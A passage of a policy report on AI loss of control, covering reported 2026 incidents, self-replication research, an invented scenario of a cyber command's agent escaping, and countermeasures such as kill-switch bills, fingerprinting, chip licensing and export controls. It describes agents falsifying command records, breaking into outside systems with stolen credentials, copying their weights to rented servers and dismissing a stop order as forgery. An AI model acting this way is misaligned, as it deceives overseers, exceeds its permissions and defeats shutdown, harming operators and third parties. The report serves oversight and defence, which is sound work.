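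An operator also needs records it can trust. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they examined, in which the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. These were small trials and easy to spot. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding unless they mean different logs. The agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people, but an officer who relied on such a record would still be misled.

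### Whether weaker operators would do worse

OpenAI had monitoring tools, responders on call and money for outside experts, but it still missed an attack by its own agents for more than a week. Two officers who occasionally check on 300 agents would probably do worse.

Cleaning up afterwards is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing in six days just to make sense of the agents' records, which is about a fifth of what the cyber command's six servers would cost. The problem did not end in July. According to thezvi, OpenAI later learned that its agents had used credentials they found online to extract data from the US Census Bureau, and on 20 September one of its newest models got out of its sandbox again.

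But incidents at strong operators are weaker evidence about weak ones than they seem. Leading developers run the most capable models first, in very large numbers, and on the hardest tasks, so they might have more incidents than anyone else even if they were more careful. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure what the models could do. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software of its public products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

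In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers who usually cover technology and the environment use these facts to argue that there is little evidence the agents acted of their own volition. They argue that training had rewarded cheating that nobody detected, and that the agents then applied what they had learned because they had impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets and a poorly secured sandbox. They find no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. They also argue that every high-profile incident took place in a setting designed to test a model's limits, much as a test flight pushes a prototype aircraft until something breaks.

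Their account of the causes is largely the same as OpenAI's, and it is a good reason not to read the incidents as the start of a rebellion. It is less reassuring about weak operators. A model's learned habit of getting around obstacles does as much damage as a will of its own would, and the third premise is that some states won't have "reasonable safeguards". The incidents happened in a setting unlike ordinary office use but fairly close to that of a cyber command, which would remove the model's refusals, give it internet access and set it hacking tasks, some of them impossible.

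The behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests. The first OpenAI agent known to have attacked the shared server did so in May, while trying to complete a spreadsheet from files it could not open. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators calls the attack a major warning shot, and perhaps the last.

How often a weak operator's agents would misbehave is very uncertain. The command's 300 agents could finish about 3,000 tasks a day. The models in Anthropic's review broke into the wrong organisation in six of 141,006 runs, and at that rate the command's agents would do so about once a week. The agents in AISI's test misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, which for the command would mean about 250 incidents a day. Neither rate applies directly to the command, because many of Anthropic's runs may never have had a working internet connection and some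 of AISI's agents were following others. But even at the lower rate, the two officers would have to find a new incident every week among more than four million logged actions.

Sceptics also point out that all three incidents ended without lasting disaster. This was partly because the agents depended on machines that somebody could switch off, and because outsiders such as Hugging Face and the open-source maintainer defended themselves. Those reasons would hold for any operator, but the outcome also depended on how these particular operators behaved. AISI wanted to stop its agents and did so within an hour, and OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials to establish that they were investigating the same attack. A military unit would be unlikely to contact its victim. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, remarks that if the model had been Chinese,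 the same event would have been an international crisis.

So the incidents are good evidence that a poorly staffed operator would notice a failure late. They are much weaker evidence of whether the failure would then continue after the operator tried to stop it, because the models never left the testers' computers.

### Whether a model can copy itself elsewhere

In 2024, METR described how that might happen in a scenario it called rogue replication. AI agents would get hold of their own weights, earn or steal money, buy computing power, and spread copies of themselves over many hidden sites so that no single raid could remove them all. METR found no decisive obstacle to this once models became capable enough, though models at the time were not. It relied on estimates and arguments and ran no experiments.

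AISI split the problem into parts it could test, such as obtaining computing power, copying weights and setting up an agent that keeps running. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it said that success on these tests had risen from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025. It cautioned that models were still unlikely to succeed under real conditions. One reason is that a model has to complete the parts in sequence. If the parts are independent, a model that manages each of five parts 60 per cent of the time gets through all five in only about 8 per cent of attempts, though its odds improve if it can try again without anyone noticing.

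By May 2026, researchers at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, had combined hacking with self-replication. In earlier demonstrations, the agent had access to the target machine from the start. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a model broke into a machine by itself, copied all of its weights there and set up a working copy. That copy then did the same to another machine, and the chain continued over three such steps. The researchers believe they were the first to show this.

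Success rates rose quickly between model generations. Anthropic's Opus 4 succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5 in none, while the newer GPT-5.4 reached 33 per cent. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with only 27 billion parameters, also reached 33 per cent. Uuk and colleagues had judged the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" on the basis of older systems, and that judgement now seems to underestimate models' basic ability to replicate. This kind of experiment can't establish how long a copy would last on a machine whose owner maintains it.

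Copying the weights is also not enough for an agent to replicate itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a replica as complete only if it includes the weights, the application code and the software environment that they need, and if the agent deploys it on other machines without supervision. An agent that copies the weights perfectly can still fail because of a missing driver.

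Some discussions of self-replication are about a different process, in which a model trains a successor. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) showed that small models can reproduce and evolve, but found that a large model still can't replicate by teaching its offspring, for technical and economic reasons. An escaped agent wouldn't need to train a successor, since it can copy files.

Open-weight models differ from the models in the three incidents in how easily an agent can copy itself. An agent running on a closed model must first get past the developer's security and steal the weights, while one running on an open-weight model can download them from a public website. It would also need to copy the operator's fine-tuning to keep it, but engineers often store those changes in a separate file far smaller than the model.

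### Computing power and money as a limit

Schneier compares the Hugging Face attack with the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that escaped a student's control in 1988 and slowed or disabled several thousand computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. The worm could spread so widely because it was tiny and ran on ordinary machines. A trillion-parameter model needs about a whole eight-accelerator server. Many such servers exist, but nearly all are in data centres. They are expensive and usually busy, and their owners would probably notice unauthorised use.

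Qwen3.6-27B needs only one accelerator, so a model of that size could hide in many more places, but it would be less capable of staying hidden, earning money or doing serious damage. The hardware limit therefore constrains the most capable models most, although it matters less as small models improve.

An escaped agent could rent servers instead of hijacking them, but it would have to find the money. At about $3 per chip per hour, a typical price in 2025, an eight-chip server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,000 a month. During one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 tried several ways to pay for a phone number and all of them failed, though it then found a free way to do without one. This is a single case, and nobody had given the model any means of payment. An agent that a state like North Korea had put to work stealing cryptocurrency could start with a good deal of money.

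An escaped agent that uses a popular open-weight model also has a cheaper way to keep running. It could keep its notes and the small program that manages its tasks on an ordinary computer, and pay one of the many companies that sell access to such models over the internet to run the model. At 2025 prices this might cost tens of dollars a day, much of it for rereading its own notes. The operator would have no power over that account, but the company could stop the agent by cutting off its access to the model.

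An agent could also release an ordinary worm that contains no model. The worm might spread without expensive hardware and outlast the agent that wrote it. It could do great harm, but it can't plan or adapt as an agent can, and defenders have decades of experience removing worms.

### The cyber command's agent, from fault to escape

The hypothetical cyber command from the start of the report shows how the steps might fit together. Everything that follows is invented, including the numbers, and the agent would more likely have failed than succeeded at several points.

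The command downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals and fine-tunes it on accounts of past intrusions. The engineers ask it some general questions, see nothing odd, and start 300 agents on six servers with a standing order to get into a rival's government networks and stay there. The model has a fault. When it can't carry out an order, it sometimes looks for a way around the obstacle through systems that the order didn't mention. If it does this in one task out of 50, a hundred realistic test runs would have had about an 87 per cent chance of revealing the fault. Testing before use could have stopped the problem at this stage if somebody had the authority to postpone the launch.

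In the first week, the rival's foreign ministry disconnects one of its networks from the internet, so the agents assigned to that network can no longer follow the order to stay. One of them breaks into a company in a third country that handles the ministry's email. The command had not restricted its agents to an approved list of addresses, because the general wanted them to be able to follow a target anywhere. Such a list would probably have stopped this agent, although OpenAI's agents did find a way round a restriction of that kind.

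The two officers rely on daily summaries that the agents write themselves. This agent's summary reads "access maintained", which is true in a sense. A second model reading the logs would have flagged the connections to a company unrelated to the order, and an analyst could have stopped the agent that afternoon. On the ninth day, one of the officers happens to see the company's name and tells his colonel, who keeps quiet because he has already reported the operation as a success. Honest reporting would have brought the problem to someone who could end the operation while it was still small.

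By the third week, the agents have entered a dozen companies in several countries and are leaving each other notes and passwords in one company's storage. Every agent still runs on the command's six servers, so a duty officer with the authority to halt them could stop them all by cutting the electricity. The notes would still be there for the next batch of agents to find, so the command would also have to delete them before it started again.

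The command then schedules a weekend of maintenance, which one agent reads about in a message to staff. Nobody trained the agent to want to survive, but it treats the interruption as an obstacle to its order to stay. It uses a password from one of the companies to rent an eight-chip server in that company's name, downloads the public version of its own weights and starts a copy. That copy later starts another in a different country.

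This is the least likely part of the story. The agent has to find a large enough machine and get complicated software working without help, and the company has to overlook a bill of nearly $600 a day. Most attempts would probably fail, but 300 agents could make many attempts. The command might also have prevented this by limiting its agents' permissions, so that they had no access to staff messages and needed an officer's approval for each use of a stolen password.

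In the fifth week one of the companies complains publicly, and the general orders a halt. The officers cut the power and all 300 agents stop, but the two copies abroad keep running. The officers can't log in to those machines and don't know where they are. They leave a stop order in the storage where the agents exchanged notes, but the copies treat it as a forgery. That has some precedent, since OpenAI's agents began to sign their messages cryptographically after others had impersonated them.

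If the command had rehearsed a shutdown, it would have known whether its agents obeyed an order to stop, and it would have kept a record of every outside system they had entered. The officers couldn't stop the copies with such a record, but they would know whom to warn, if their superiors allowed it.

At this point the operator can no longer stop its own system. This is still not a loss of control by the definition Bengio and colleagues use, because the firms that own the two rented servers could switch them off in a minute if they knew what was running there.

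## Technical ways to limit, find and shut down a running copy

The model's developer could do very little to stop the two escaped copies. Once the weights are on somebody else's machines, the developer can no longer replace a faulty version, watch what the model does, close a user's account or switch the model off. It can still publish a corrected version, but the operator has to choose to install it and then repeat its own fine-tuning.

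Two events in the summer of 2026 show how much easier it is to shut down a hosted model than one whose weights are public. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government later removed the controls (NCUSCR, *Open or Closed*). On 27 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which independent measures place within one generation of the American frontier (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). No order could now shut down Kimi K3 in the same way, because nobody has a list of the copies.

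### What the proposed US "kill switch" would reach

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, two members of the US Congress, proposed a bill on shutting down AI models. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so, and defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company would carry out the order on its own servers, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, and the government would not have a switch of its own.

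The bill covers a company only if it operates the model, offers it to others through a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developing the model must also have taken computing power worth more than $100 million. A foreign cyber command that runs a downloaded copy would not be covered even if American law applied to it, because it sells nothing. The bill mentions published weights only once, as something the department must consider when it updates these definitions. A later rule could cover developers that publish their weights, but it could not enable them to stop copies that others have already downloaded.

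The bill would help if a weak state rented a closed American model, or if an escaped agent were paying a large American company to run its model. Smaller companies that host open models would probably fall below the revenue threshold.

By 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the end of the year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough in an emergency. He also warns, in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that companies might do only the legal minimum. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone,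 Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that proposals for kill switches leave unclear who would use them, when, and what they would shut off. A kill switch would not shut off a downloaded copy.

### Limits built in before release

A developer that can't recall a model once it is published can still try to make it less dangerous beforehand, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out text that could help somebody make a biological weapon. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also substantially resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (small adjustments to the weights) on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

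That is much better than other methods had achieved, but the attack still took little computing power. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations, which a single H200 chip running at 40 per cent of its rated speed could do in about nine hours. An attacker would find it harder to collect the text and know which parts are right. Filtering therefore works best against people who don't already have the expertise, and a state with a biological weapons programme may have both the text and the experts.

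O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt or the model found it with a search tool. Results for Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, are even less encouraging. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people and recovered some of the ability the developers had tried to withhold.

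Another approach is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer simulates attacks on the model during training and rewards it for keeping its safeguards. The best-known method is TAR, by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), which withstood most of the attacks they tested, of up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. A few months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed that small changes to the attack, such as a different fine-tuning set-up, could break the protection. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) needed no more than 16 fine-tuning steps to undo leading methods of making a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. A developer's claim that a safeguard survives thousands of steps is therefore weak evidence until outsiders have tried to break it.

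Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. Making a dangerous pathogen depends partly on specific facts that most users don't need, many of which appear in a fairly small number of specialised papers. Hacking depends on reading code, finding mistakes and using tools, the same skills that make a model useful to programmers. A developer could remove descriptions of known attacks, but a model that can find flaws for programmers to fix can usually find them for attackers too.

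This is a serious limitation for loss of control, because an agent escapes by breaking into machines, renting servers and installing software. Nearly all the work on durable safeguards is about misuse, and it measures success by whether an attacker can make the model help with something harmful. A filtered model would know less about pathogens, which would limit the damage it could do if it were misaligned, but it would be no more likely to obey its operator.

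There is a little research on making models' good behaviour harder to train away. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AI systems to the early training data of small models. This cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent, and part of the improvement survived later training. That later training was the ordinary kind that turns a raw model into an assistant, and a cyber command fine-tuning its copy on intrusions would be a much harsher test.

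Staged release gives a developer time to find problems while it can still withdraw the model. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November. Today a developer might offer a model through its own service for several months before publishing the weights. It could also fine-tune the model to be as dangerous as possible and test the result, as OpenAI did with its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025.

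Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model. Anthropic took about three months to notice the first break-in by its models, so 11 days is probably too short to find faults of that kind. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that American developers publish capable models on a predictable schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation, in exchange for protection from competition law when they cooperate on security. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, also calls for standards for such releases, along with technical safeguards and better preparation by society. The main federal commitment in the United States so far is a voluntary accord that leading companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set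 their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### Signs that a copy is out of control

People can stop a runaway copy only if they notice it. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has adapted to AI a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to warn of missile launches and troop movements. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralization, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. It also describes the traces an analyst might find for several of them. For example, an agent that is acquiring resources might make unusual permission requests or connect to unexpected addresses, and a scheming one might give reasons that don't match what it did.

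They also propose a scale, with five warning levels above a baseline of zero:

- Level 1: the signs appear only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2: there are isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings agree.
- Level 3: incidents in different deployments show a consistent pattern, or two indicators appear together in one system.
- Level 4: incidents are widespread, three or more indicators appear in a single case, or there is concealment and measurable harm.
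- Level 5: the means of control have failed, corrective measures don't work, and the harm is large.

The scale is hard to apply to the incidents of 2026. The attack on Hugging Face began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But the agents also took resources without permission, falsified some records and harmed a real company, which fits much of level 4. The scale appeared five months before the attack, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not say which level they thought the world had reached. They warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in wide use and act faster than people can respond.

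A more basic problem is that most of these traces are in the operator's own logs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call for continuous monitoring after a model goes into use, and expect failures to last longer where oversight is weak. Their example is an aid agency's AI system that learns to maximise delivery speed and neglects people who are hard to reach. Nobody outside the agency would notice until those people complained, and during a war there might be no one to take their complaints.

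### Recognising the model and the agent

Fingerprinting identifies which model produced a set of answers. Some methods use patterns already present in a model's answers. LLMmap, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), could tell 42 model versions apart with over 95 per cent accuracy after as few as eight questions. Other methods plant a fingerprint in the model. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to give a particular reply to a secret phrase, and the reply usually survived later fine-tuning. Planted fingerprints are less reliable against someone trying to remove them. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) defeated several fingerprinting methods without making the models much less useful.

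To use a fingerprint, an investigator has to query the model or examine its files, and an escaped agent has no reason to answer a stranger's queries. A cloud company could search its customers' storage for files that match published weights, but many of the matches would belong to legitimate users. Fingerprinting is more useful for a stolen closed model, because no outsider should have a copy. It might also help investigators connect two break-ins by showing that both involved the same fine-tuned model.

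A developer could in theory use the same technique to plant a stop phrase that makes every copy of a model shut down. But someone would have to get the phrase into the runaway copy's input, and anyone who discovered it could shut down the copies that hospitals and businesses use legitimately. A cyber command that suspected such a phrase existed would try to remove it through further training.

Agent identification takes the opposite approach by having well-behaved agents identify themselves. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's web requests in 2025 so that websites could verify where they came from. In September 2026 two members of Congress announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on tracking agents and verifying who built them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are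 lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A rogue agent wouldn't carry a valid identity, but neither would a spy agency's agent working as intended. Identification helps only if banks, cloud companies and other services start refusing agents without it and can tell an unidentified agent from a person.

Decoys can help with that last problem. Reworr and Volkov (2024) set up servers that looked easy to break into and hid instructions on them that a language model might follow but a person or an ordinary program would ignore. They measured how quickly each visitor replied, too. In three months, they recorded about eight million break-in attempts and identified eight likely AI agents. AI attackers have surely become more common since then, but the hidden instructions may work less well, since GLM-5.2 resisted attacks of this general kind in CAISI's tests.

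Cloud and network operators have the widest view, but each sees only part of the activity. Hugging Face discovered the attack on itself, and an outside software library removed the malicious package that Mythos 5 had published. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency proposes a council that would combine warning signs and regularly assess the most dangerous plausible explanation for them. Combining them matters because an odd server bill, a strange login and a malicious package look unimportant separately. Her agency had already brought AI companies, infrastructure operators and officials together to share sensitive threat reports.

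If the copy runs inside a closed state network, most of these methods reveal nothing to outsiders:

| Method | What it needs | What outsiders learn about a copy in a closed network |
|---|---|---|
| The seven indicators | Logs of the agent's actions and reasoning | Nothing, unless the state shares its logs |
| Fingerprinting | Answers from the model, or its files | Nothing |
| Agent identification | Contact with a service that checks identities | Nothing |
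| Decoy servers | An agent that attacks outside systems | Nothing |
| Cloud reports | A copy on the provider's machines | Nothing |
| Network reports | Traffic that crosses other networks | Nothing while the network stays closed |

A network with no outside connection also confines the agent, so outsiders' inability to see inside matters most for harm within the state. A cyber command's network has to be open in at least one direction. Outsiders could then detect attacks on the targeted networks, but they would struggle to tell whether the agent had disobeyed or followed orders.

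### Cloud companies and accounts

If a copy runs on a rented server, the company that owns the server can shut it down. Identity checks might stop the copy from getting a server at all. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report foreign customers who train large AI models that could be used in malicious cyber activity. The department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. The proposed reporting requirement covered only training, so it would not have caught a customer who only ran a finished model on one server.

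Export controls have also begun to cover remote use of computing power, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. That could make it illegal for a provider to rent advanced chips to a sanctioned state, but the provider has to know who the customer is. A spy agency can rent through a front company. An escaped AI agent using a real company's stolen credentials would also pass most identity checks, because the company exists and can pay. A phone call to the company's finance department before a first large order would be a better safeguard and would cost very little.

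Closing accounts is the fastest measure and needs no new law, since providers' terms of service generally let them suspend a customer who breaks into other people's systems. This worked in the Hugging Face attack once the company revoked the stolen credentials. But an agent may have several accounts, and closing one could prompt it to move to another. Providers would do better to close all the accounts they can find at the same time, after saving a copy of the machine's memory and files to learn where else the agent has been.

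Removing a model from hosting services would stop agents that pay for access to it. But Manhattan Institute notes that any company with servers can host an open model, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. Every host would have to cooperate, including those in countries with little interest in doing so. Removal would also cut off every legitimate customer, so a host that can identify the agent's account would rather close only that account. Hugging Face could delete the public files, but anyone who had already downloaded them could put them back online.

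The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that American policy concentrates too much on denying chips to rivals and too little on cloud services, identity systems and monitoring, where AI systems interact with the rest of the world. The argument is persuasive for agents on the internet, but this approach doesn't help with a state that runs its model on servers it already owns.

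### Chips that report their location or stop working

Chips are harder to copy than weights, so several proposals would build controls into them. The simplest is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 8 milliseconds can be at most 800 kilometres away. If a company says its chips are in Singapore but they are in Pyongyang, about 4,700 kilometres away, a server in Singapore would wait at least 47 milliseconds for a reply. Delaying the reply only makes a chip seem further away, so to fake a closer location the company would have to extract the key and reply from a machine nearer the server.

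Nvidia had built optional software of this kind by December 2025. The Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that chips stay in authorised places, was going through Congress in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). In November a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset strengthened support for tighter controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties were pushing to include such controls in the year-end defence bill.

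A location check can find a smuggled chip but doesn't stop it from working, and a state can block the check by disconnecting the chip from the internet. The seller would then know something was wrong because the chip hadn't responded, perhaps soon enough to refuse the next order.

A stronger proposal is a chip that needs a new digital licence at intervals and slows down or stops without one. This would work on a closed network, because an official could carry the licence in on a memory stick. With a 90-day licence, a state could keep running its model for up to three months after the issuer refused to renew, whereas the invented cyber command lost control of its agents in about five weeks. A shorter licence would stop the chips sooner, but a late delivery could then shut down a hospital's servers.

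Hardware limits of this type are still proposals and prototypes. Chips already sold don't have them and could run for years, so even a perfect design introduced tomorrow would have little effect at first. Nvidia has argued that chips should contain no kill switches because attackers could use them. That concern is reasonable, but it also applies to most remote update systems. Licensed chips would also give the country issuing the licences power over every country that bought the chips, which might lead some buyers to choose a Chinese supplier.

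A vendor that sells a model to a state can already keep some remote control over it. Recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, which can keep the weights encrypted except inside protected hardware. A vendor that installs a model on the customer's premises can hold the decryption key and refuse to supply it the next time the system starts. To stop a system that is already running, the vendor would need software that periodically checks for permission. None of this works if the state downloaded open weights, which are not encrypted.

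### Export controls

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Possible chokepoints include chips, cloud services and the moment before a model is published.

Export controls on chips have reduced the computing power available to Chinese companies, according to Chatham House, but did not prevent DeepSeek from developing highly competitive models. Enforcement is also weak. Lawfare's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) describes how buyers evade the rules by smuggling, shipping through third countries and using shell companies, while officials mostly investigate after the chips have gone. A state that needs only a few dozen chips, which fit in a small van, is harder to stop than one that needs 100,000.

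The United States has also tried to control weights. A January 2025 rule covered the weights of some advanced closed models but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, excluded any model whose weights were public. The government announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. The directive to Anthropic followed in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the episode showed the government has great power over frontier models but no coherent legal standard for using it. The directive applied to a company that sells access from its own servers, which was already the easiest case to control.

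A control on publication would be more relevant here, but it faces serious objections. An article in Just Security argues that developers would have to check every user's identity, which would destroy the openness that makes such models useful, and that foreign risks would remain. American courts might also object, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) advises that any licensing system should protect free speech in case they do.

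China's decision may matter more, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its list of controlled exports. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the thresholds include 10²⁶ calculations in training, two trillion parameters, and a world top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards. The controls would not cover access through apps and hosted services, so they would tend to push foreign users towards services that a developer can monitor and switch off.

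The consultation on the draft ended on 15 November. In the meantime, the draft requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies, including when they license technology abroad. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that what counts as an export is less clear for a model than for a physical good. If publishing weights counts, the next generation of Chinese models could become much harder for a weaker state to download, though Kimi K3 and earlier models would remain available.

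### Three places a copy might run

How well these measures work depends on who controls the machine. The copy might run on servers the state rents abroad, in the state's own data centre, or on machines an agent has hijacked.

| Measure | Rented servers abroad | The state's own data centre | Hijacked machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits trained into the weights | Work unless the state removes them | Work unless the state removes them | Work if the copied version still has them |
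| Monitoring for warning signs | Partly, from the provider's records | Only with the state's consent | Partly, by each machine's owner |
| Identity checks and closed accounts | Yes | No | Only for accounts the agent uses |
| Removing hosted copies | Only if the agent uses them | No | Only if the agent uses them |
| Chip location checks | Add little, since the provider knows where its chips are | May expose smuggled chips | No, since the chips are where they should be |
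| Expiring chip licences (not yet in use) | Yes | On new chips, once the licence runs out | Yes, but they also stop the owner's work |
| Export controls | Can bar a provider from serving the state | Limit new chips but not existing ones | No |
| Switching off the machine | The provider can do it | Only with the state's consent | Each owner has to do it |

A running copy is easiest to shut down on rented servers, because the provider can stop it within minutes, whether or not the state agrees. The provider can also preserve evidence of where else the agent has been. The main difficulties are identifying the right customer and persuading a provider to act when its government is friendly with the state. The provider also has to act before the agent copies itself elsewhere.

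When a copy runs in the state's own data centre, stopping it depends almost entirely on the state. Other countries can block traffic from the state's known addresses, but agents that work through hijacked machines will appear to come from somewhere else. More drastic options, such as cutting the whole country off from the internet, are for governments to decide. The operator can still cut the power, so a copy that runs nowhere else is out of control only if the officials who could stop it don't know that they should, don't want to, or rely on it too heavily to do without it. Outsiders could help a willing state a great deal, for example by reading its logs or advising on what to disconnect first.

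Shutting down copies on hijacked machines does not require the state's consent, but it does require action from many owners, who may not know that anything is wrong. Their success depends on how fast they find and remove copies compared with how fast the copies multiply. Suppose each copy starts a new one every ten days on average. If owners remove each copy after five days, it produces an average of half a copy, so 100 copies lead to about 100 more in total before they die out. If removal takes 20 days, each copy produces two, so 100 copies lead to 200 new ones, and those lead to 400. The number of suitable machines would limit this growth.

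Defenders can improve these odds by fixing the flaw that the copies use to break in, which slows all of them at once. But they may have no central point to attack, because copies that each run their own model don't need a control server. The Emotet criminal network did rely on control servers, so police in eight countries were able to seize them in 2021 and use them to send a removal program to the infected machines. The most useful help might come from the original operator, which could supply its fine-tuned weights for fingerprinting and a list of every system its agents had entered, but it would have to admit to the intrusions.

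## What other governments can do

The operator knows more than anyone else about its escaped agents, and it may have hundreds more running in a building that no foreign official can enter. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes that dealing with a system established in several countries requires either coordination or violating other nations' sovereignty. Governments' options range from a phone call to nuclear weapons. The milder options mostly depend on the operator's consent, and the harshest could do more damage than the escaped agents.

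Just after an escape, acting quickly matters more than using force. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on a few identifiable machines. The cyber command's two escaped copies are at roughly this stage, so well-informed phone calls could still be enough to contain them.

### Who would call whom

Several parties might learn enough to raise the alarm, but each has a reason not to:

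| Who notices | Whom to call | What might prevent the call |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | The firms and governments whose networks its agents entered | It would have to admit to spying |
| A victim's government | The operator's government | It may not know who the operator is, and asking would reveal what it has detected |
| The developer, after finding a fault in a published model | Everyone who runs the model | It has no list of them, so it would have to announce the fault publicly |
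| A government whose cloud company hosts a copy | The company, then other victims | It may take the copy for ordinary espionage and prefer to watch it |

The state running the model has the strongest reasons to keep quiet. To give a useful warning, it would have to name the companies its agents had entered, which would end its access to all of them and give its victims evidence of the intrusions. Its leaders may not know anything has gone wrong, as in the invented case.

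The Soviet Union behaved much like this after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. It announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires states to report reactor accidents whose radiation may cross a border, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons stayed voluntary. A similar agreement on AI would probably exempt military systems too, so it wouldn't cover the cyber command.

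Other governments could make a warning less damaging to the state that gives it by asking for less information. The addresses of affected machines and a fingerprint of the fine-tuned model are enough to start a search, and neither reveals what the agents were looking for. The state could also send the warning through an intermediary. The United States has no embassy in North Korea or Iran, and has long relied on Sweden to represent it in the first and Switzerland in the second.

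When copies of an AI agent run on hijacked machines in many countries, a clean-up can still respect each country's sovereignty. In 2023 the French security firm Sekoia took control of an internet address that sent commands to machines infected with the PlugX worm, and it later worked out how to make those machines delete the worm. It let each country's authorities decide whether to remove the worm from machines there. This approach leaves the worm in place wherever a government doesn't reply, and copies of an AI agent may have no such address to take over.

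### What the US–China channel covers

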